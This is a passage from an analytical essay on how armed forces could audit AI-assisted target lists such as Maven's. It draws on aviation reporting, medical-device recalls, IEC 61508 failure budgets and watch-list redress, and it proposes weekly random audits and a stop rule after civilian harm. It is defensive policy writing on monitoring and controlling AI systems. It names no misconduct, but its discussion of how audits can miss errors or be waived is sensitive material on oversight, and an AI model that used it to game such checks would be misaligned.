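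Military officers have a stronger practical concern that safeguards can also lead to deaths. If an expired entry turns out to be a working missile launcher, it may kill soldiers or civilians on the other side during the delay. A full analysis would treat a missed military target as a second hazard, and would probably justify different rules for a launcher preparing to fire and a building that has stood for ten years. A commander might override the lock to strike the launcher and sign for the risk, but there is usually time to take a new picture of the building.

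## What civilian safety practice would add

Under MIL-STD-882, the armed forces judge their own risks. Civilian fields rely more on outsiders, who collect reports of mistakes, investigate accidents, order dangerous products off the market or hear complaints. Four civilian practices could help find civilians wrongly marked as targets, but they would need changes because people on a target list seldom know they are on it.

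### Near misses and independent investigators in aviation

In 1974 an airline crew approaching Washington narrowly missed a mountain. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, the airline quickly warned its own crews, but nobody told other airlines. A few weeks later a TWA jet hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The government responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report mistakes and close calls in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The founders wanted a neutral third party, according to AVweb's *ASRS*, and NASA has no power to suspend a pilot's licence. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System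 (ASRS)*.

Pilots also have a personal reason to report, because someone who breaks a rule by accident can avoid the penalty by sending NASA an account within 10 days. Exceptions include pilots with another violation in the previous five years and mistakes that reveal a lack of competence (NASA, 2021).

A comparable near miss in targeting would be an attack that a crew calls off after seeing children in the yard. The target may have been wrongly marked, but nobody is hurt, so US rules don't require a civilian harm assessment. Under an aviation-style system, the crew would report it to an office outside their command, which would warn everyone holding similar entries. The 2019 warning about the school in Minab spread even less far than the first airline's warning. AOPA, an American pilots' association, reports that NASA modelled its early work on a military reporting scheme, so the idea would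 not be new to armed forces.

Voluntary reports can't establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported. They also depend on someone noticing the mistake, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name will rarely notice one.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, has been independent of the regulator and the airlines since 1975. It publishes its findings but can't punish anyone. An independent board could have published its findings on Minab without approval from Central Command or the defence secretary. It probably couldn't have visited Minab during the war, but most of the evidence about how the school came to be listed is in American databases.

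### Mandatory reports and recalls in medicine

The Food and Drug Administration's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* explains that manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain injuries and faults involving medical devices to the agency. These can include faults that have hurt nobody but would probably kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again.

Under the FDA regulation, a manufacturer normally has 30 days to report an event after any employee learns of it. If US targeting had worked under this rule, the analyst's knowledge would have counted as the organisation's knowledge, and the military could not have said that the 2019 warning never reached the right people. The reporting deadline would have passed about six years before the missile hit the school.

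The reporting duty also covers harm that a device may have contributed to through a user's mistake. A device maker that denied responsibility, as Palantir did after Minab, would still have to file a report.

If a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a medical device to reduce a health risk, it must tell the FDA within 10 working days. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA Medical Device Recalls Guide* adds that the agency can order a recall when voluntary action isn't enough. A recall covers the device that hurt someone and the others with the same fault.

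For a target list, a recall would mean suspending every entry that might share the cause of a known error. After Minab, staff could have suspended all entries for compounds that had changed shape since the last detailed review. But a recall works only if the people responsible for the other entries hear about the fault. Central Command reportedly let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews.

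The FDA also keeps a public database of device reports with sensitive details removed, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A military version could publish the type of error without naming the place or the source. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, describes a Senate draft of the annual defence bill that included a repository of AI failures. To help detect wrongly marked civilians, the repository would also have to accept cases in which the software worked but the record was wrong.

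### A tolerable failure rate in industry

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants state in advance how often a safeguard may fail. They follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. They first estimate how often a dangerous event would occur without the safeguard, then decide what frequency is tolerable. The gap between the two determines how reliable the safeguard must be. The standard has four levels for safeguards that act only occasionally, and the ILO Encyclopaedia, published by the UN's labour agency, sets out the approach:

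| Safety integrity level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

If 5 percent of the entries that staff nominate are wrong, and the force will tolerate 0.1 percent on the final list, the checks may miss only about 2 percent of the wrong entries. That requirement falls within level 1, the least demanding level. A single human review would fail it even if the reviewer missed only 7 percent of the errors, the better of the two results in Wolfe's image-search experiment.

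The standard also limits how reliable a company may claim its system is. According to HSE, Britain's safety regulator, no one may claim a rate below one dangerous failure per billion hours, even for the best systems in continuous use. For an ordinary control system not designed to the standard, the limit is one per 100,000 hours. If the same approach applied to targeting, Central Command staff could not have counted on Maven to catch outdated records until someone had tested whether it could. HSE also wants safety systems to be separate from the ordinary controls, and a reviewer who relies on the same database as the target file doesn't meet that condition.

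IEC 61508 does not set a tolerable level of risk, so someone has to choose a figure and justify it. For a chemical plant, workers and neighbours can at least take part in that debate. It is also easier to estimate how often valves fail from random wear than how often records are out of date.

### Redress for people on watch lists

Travel watch lists resemble target lists more closely, because they also name people whom a government suspects. The Government Accountability Office's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes several ways in which the US list goes wrong. A traveller may share a name with a suspect, an innocent person's details may end up in a suspect's record, or someone may stay on the list after the evidence no longer supports listing them.

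Travellers who run into trouble can complain to the Department of Homeland Security. Between December 2021 and September 2023, US citizens, nationals and permanent residents filed about 20,000 complaints, of which 289 involved the watch list:

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the list | 88 | 31% |
| Mistaken for someone on the list | 21 | 7% |
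| Moved to a less restrictive category | 9 | 3% |

About two complaints in five led to a correction or uncovered a case of mistaken identity. That share isn't the list's error rate, because people who complain are probably more likely than others to be wrongly listed, and some of the 88 may have belonged on the list when officials added them.

The process has serious flaws. The government generally neither confirms nor denies that someone is listed, so most applicants never learn whether they were. People denied boarding because of the No Fly List can ask for the reasons, but only nine did so in this period. Officials downgraded one person's status and had not resolved the other eight cases by the end of the period. GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies.

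One part of the process, recording mistaken matches so they aren't repeated, would transfer easily. When airport security confuses a traveller with someone on a watchlist, staff can add the traveller to a "Cleared List" to prevent the same confusion next time. A targeting force could likewise record that a man now carries his brother's old phone, so that the software doesn't mark him again.

The right to complain that exists in civilian safety practice doesn't carry over to targeting. A real fighter who learned that he was on a target list could change his phone and move house, and a civilian has no safe way to ask whether he is on one. Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria, sued in 2017 after five explosions near him in the summer of 2016. His co-plaintiff was Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom the NSA's slides had labelled a member of al-Qaeda. A judge dismissed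 Zaidan's claims because he hadn't shown enough to have standing, meaning the right to bring the case.

Kareem got a little further. He asked whether the United States had targeted him and why, and the government answered that the information was a state secret. In *Zaidan et al v. Trump et al* (2019), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that claim, after asking what right could be more essential than due process before the government takes a life. In *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel* (2021), the D.C. Circuit ruled that he had no standing either, because several armies were bombing Idlib and Aleppo that summer and he couldn't plausibly show that the strikes were American and aimed at him. Reprieve, a human rights group, reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

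Kareem could not ask a court for information that only the government had without already having that information. Since the person on the list can't make the case, someone with access to the file would have to make it for them. Ilya Somin, a law professor, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that Congress consider an independent court to oversee drone strikes in advance. International Policy Digest's *Drone Strikes and a Strategic Case for Adversarial Due Process* proposes arbitrators inside the executive branch who would hear both sides.

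In *A “Drone Court”*, Johnson (2013), the Pentagon's former top lawyer, doubted that such a court would work. He predicted that judges would hear only the government's side and approve almost everything. He also said that the answers to some questions change too fast for a court, and recalled that the feasibility of capturing one person had changed several times in a single night. But he thought a court could plausibly decide whether the person really was a senior al-Qaeda leader. That is the question that matters for a wrong mark, and its answer usually changes more slowly.

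An advocate with a security clearance, assigned to argue that the target is a civilian, would address Johnson's objection to one-sided hearings. The advocate would need the power to request new evidence, because arguing from the same file would add little. No advocate could argue 13,000 cases, so a force would have to reserve hearings for disputed entries and check a sample of the rest.

### A weekly audit

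A bill introduced in Congress in August 2025 would set up monthly random audits of the names that Homeland Security nominates to watch lists, with rapid notice to other agencies when an entry is wrong (LegisTrack, *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act*, 2025).

Under a similar scheme for a target list, an independent team could draw 300 entries at random each week. The team would not see the software's scores or earlier reviewers' decisions, and it would look for fresh evidence before reading the file's description. The force would remove every wrong mark the team found. If the team found 11 or more, the force would stop using the list for planned attacks until staff had found the cause and corrected the entries it affected.

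The trigger of 11 suits a limit of 2 percent. That limit is only an illustration, and nothing in law or ethics makes 2 percent acceptable. A list at exactly 2 percent would produce six errors in an average sample, but a halt at seven would stop such a list in nearly four weeks out of ten by chance alone. A trigger of 11 gives these results:

| True share of wrong marks | Average errors in 300 | Chance of a halt each week |
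|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 6 | 4% |
| 3% | 9 | 29% |
| 4% | 12 | 66% |
| 5% | 15 | 89% |
| 10% | 30 | nearly 100% |

A list exactly at the limit would therefore be halted about twice a year. If the true rate were 5 percent, the list would have just over a 1 percent chance of going two weeks without a halt. A rate of 3 percent is harder to detect, but four weeks of samples would trigger at least one halt about 75 percent of the time.

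The audit is much better at measuring a list's error rate than at removing wrong marks. At a 2 percent error rate, a list of 13,000 has 260 wrong marks, and the team would find about six a week. A particular entry, such as the school in Minab, would have a 2 percent chance of selection in any week and a 70 percent chance over a year. Most corrections would have to come from recalls, after the team traced an error to a cause that other entries share.

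These chances assume that the team recognises every wrong mark. If it recognised only half, a list with a 5 percent error rate would trigger a halt in about one week in seven. Supervisors could measure the share of wrong marks the team recognises by planting known errors in the sample.

The number of analysts needed depends on how much new evidence the team gathers. At half an hour per entry, 300 entries take 150 hours, a week's work for about four full-time analysts. At two hours per entry, the same week's work would take 15 analysts, close to the 16 people Central Command once had for all its work on civilian harm.

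The sample should include targets that people proposed as well as those from software. Lawfare argues that the problem at Minab was the military's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI played a part. Recording whether each target came from a person or from software would also let the force compare their error rates.

### A pause after grave harm

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a rule that would apply after a strike. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role. Hudson compares the rule to the "error budget" that software companies use. When a service fails more often than its engineers agreed to allow, they stop releasing new features until they have fixed the problem.

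In a related recommendation, the International Committee of the Red Cross calls on armed forces to retest or suspend AI systems when doubts about safety or legality emerge. Hudson notes that the House defence bill for 2027 wouldn't require a pause after a disaster. Wilbanks and Chappell reviewed the Senate's proposals the same month in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) and also found important gaps in civilian protection.

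The stop rule and the audit would catch different failures. An audit can stop a bad list from being used before anyone dies, but its sample might miss the one entry that leads to a massacre. The stop rule would have applied at Minab even if every other entry had been correct, but it would do nothing about hundreds of strikes that each killed a few people and attracted no attention.

Hudson's rule would need precise definitions. Maven supported nearly all US strikes in Iran, so suspending it "in comparable missions" could mean anything from pausing strikes on old fixed sites to stopping most of the air campaign. The rule would also give commanders a reason to doubt reports of harm, because they could lose the system if they accepted one. An independent body would therefore have to decide when evidence is credible.

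### Whether a war leaves time for audits

On 5 June President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. Officials would probably see an audit that can halt a target list as one of those barriers. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would be useful in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be much greater.

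The audit team doesn't need to grow with the target list, because a random sample of 300 is almost as informative about a list of 100,000 as about a list of 13,000. The team works alongside the planners and delays strikes only if it finds too many errors.

Pace is a bigger problem. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the Iran war. If 5 percent of those targets had been wrongly marked, the force would have hit about 120 wrongly marked targets before the first weekly audit result. For fixed sites, a force can solve this by running the audit in peacetime, when a halt disrupts little. That doesn't help with moving targets. Just Security describes an Israeli missile that hit a family's car in southern Lebanon in November 2023, killing a grandmother and three of her granddaughters. If troops pick out a car only minutes before firing, it may never appear on a list to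 sample from. A team could review such strikes afterwards, but nobody has a good way to audit them in advance.

A halt during heavy fighting would also need exceptions, for example when a listed launcher is about to fire. A commander under pressure could interpret those exceptions so broadly that they cover almost everything.

### Secrecy and an enemy who learns the checks

Governments have good reasons to keep these lists secret. In Kareem's case, the district judge found that disclosure could expose intelligence sources and help people avoid detection. But an auditor with a security clearance can read the files without disclosing them to the person listed. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board already have this kind of access to classified records of a surveillance programme that collects foreigners' communications. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs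 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) credits the board with a major role in exposing violations.

This arrangement is fragile. In January 2025 Trump fired the same board's three Democratic members, leaving one member, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. By April 2026 that member was issuing reports alone. Secrecy doesn't prevent an audit, but it makes it hard for the public to notice when an audit has lost its independence. Fixed terms and a duty to publish the error rate would help, though a determined president might get around both.

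An enemy might also exploit the checks, for instance by putting a playground inside a barracks. Publishing the sample size and the trigger wouldn't make this much easier, because neither reveals which signs the software looks for or which entries the team will draw. To raise the apparent error rate from 2 to 5 percent on a list of 13,000, an enemy would have to disguise about 390 sites convincingly. Disguising one valuable site well is more realistic, but enemies can already do that.

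### When nobody knows the right answer

Unlike aviation investigators, who know that a plane crashed, target auditors may never learn whether an error occurred, because they may never find out whether a man belonged to an armed group. Experts disagree about harm even when they have good records. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), clinicians and an automated judge assessed decisions that medical AI systems had made. The clinicians agreed with one another least about potential harm. The automated judge rated 50 percent of the decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5 percent in the clinicians' reference ratings. A force that used software to audit its target list could easily get an error rate that reflects the software's judgment more than the actual errors in the list.

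The best remedy is to let auditors answer "can't tell" and to count those entries separately. If they find six wrong marks and 40 uncertain ones among 300, the error rate is between about 2 and 15 percent. The force could suspend the uncertain entries until it has better evidence, which would also fit the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

Auditing a sample of targets works much better for buildings than for people. Auditors can often use new pictures to establish that a building is a school, but if they couldn't tell whether many of the men in the sample were civilians, the true rate of wrongly marked civilians would remain unknown. An audit also wouldn't expose an overly broad definition of a fighter if the auditors used the same definition.

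### Whether an audit would make the system respectable

Some critics would rather ban software that selects people for attack than supervise it. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for more than a decade against removing meaningful human control from decisions to use force. Such critics fear that an audit would certify the software as acceptable. Vladeck (2014) similarly wrote that proposals to oversee the US "kill list" might be meant more to legitimise the government's power than to limit it. Johnson imagined judges objecting that it wasn't their job to provide "top cover" for the executive.

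An audit that can stop a targeting system is harder to use as cover for that system's errors. If 10 percent of Lavender's list really was wrong, the scheme above would have halted it almost every week, and published halts would have given opponents better evidence than they have now. But a government could set the error limit at 15 percent, and the same list would pass. It could also give itself waivers. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* notes that earlier US guidance on AI in national security gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive its safeguards, and asks whether new safeguards will become a box-checking exercise.

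Someone who believes that software should never score people for killing will object under any limit, however low the error rate, because the objection also applies to correctly marked fighters. That person could still support auditing the lists already in use, since a ban might take years and the civilians on those lists are in danger now.
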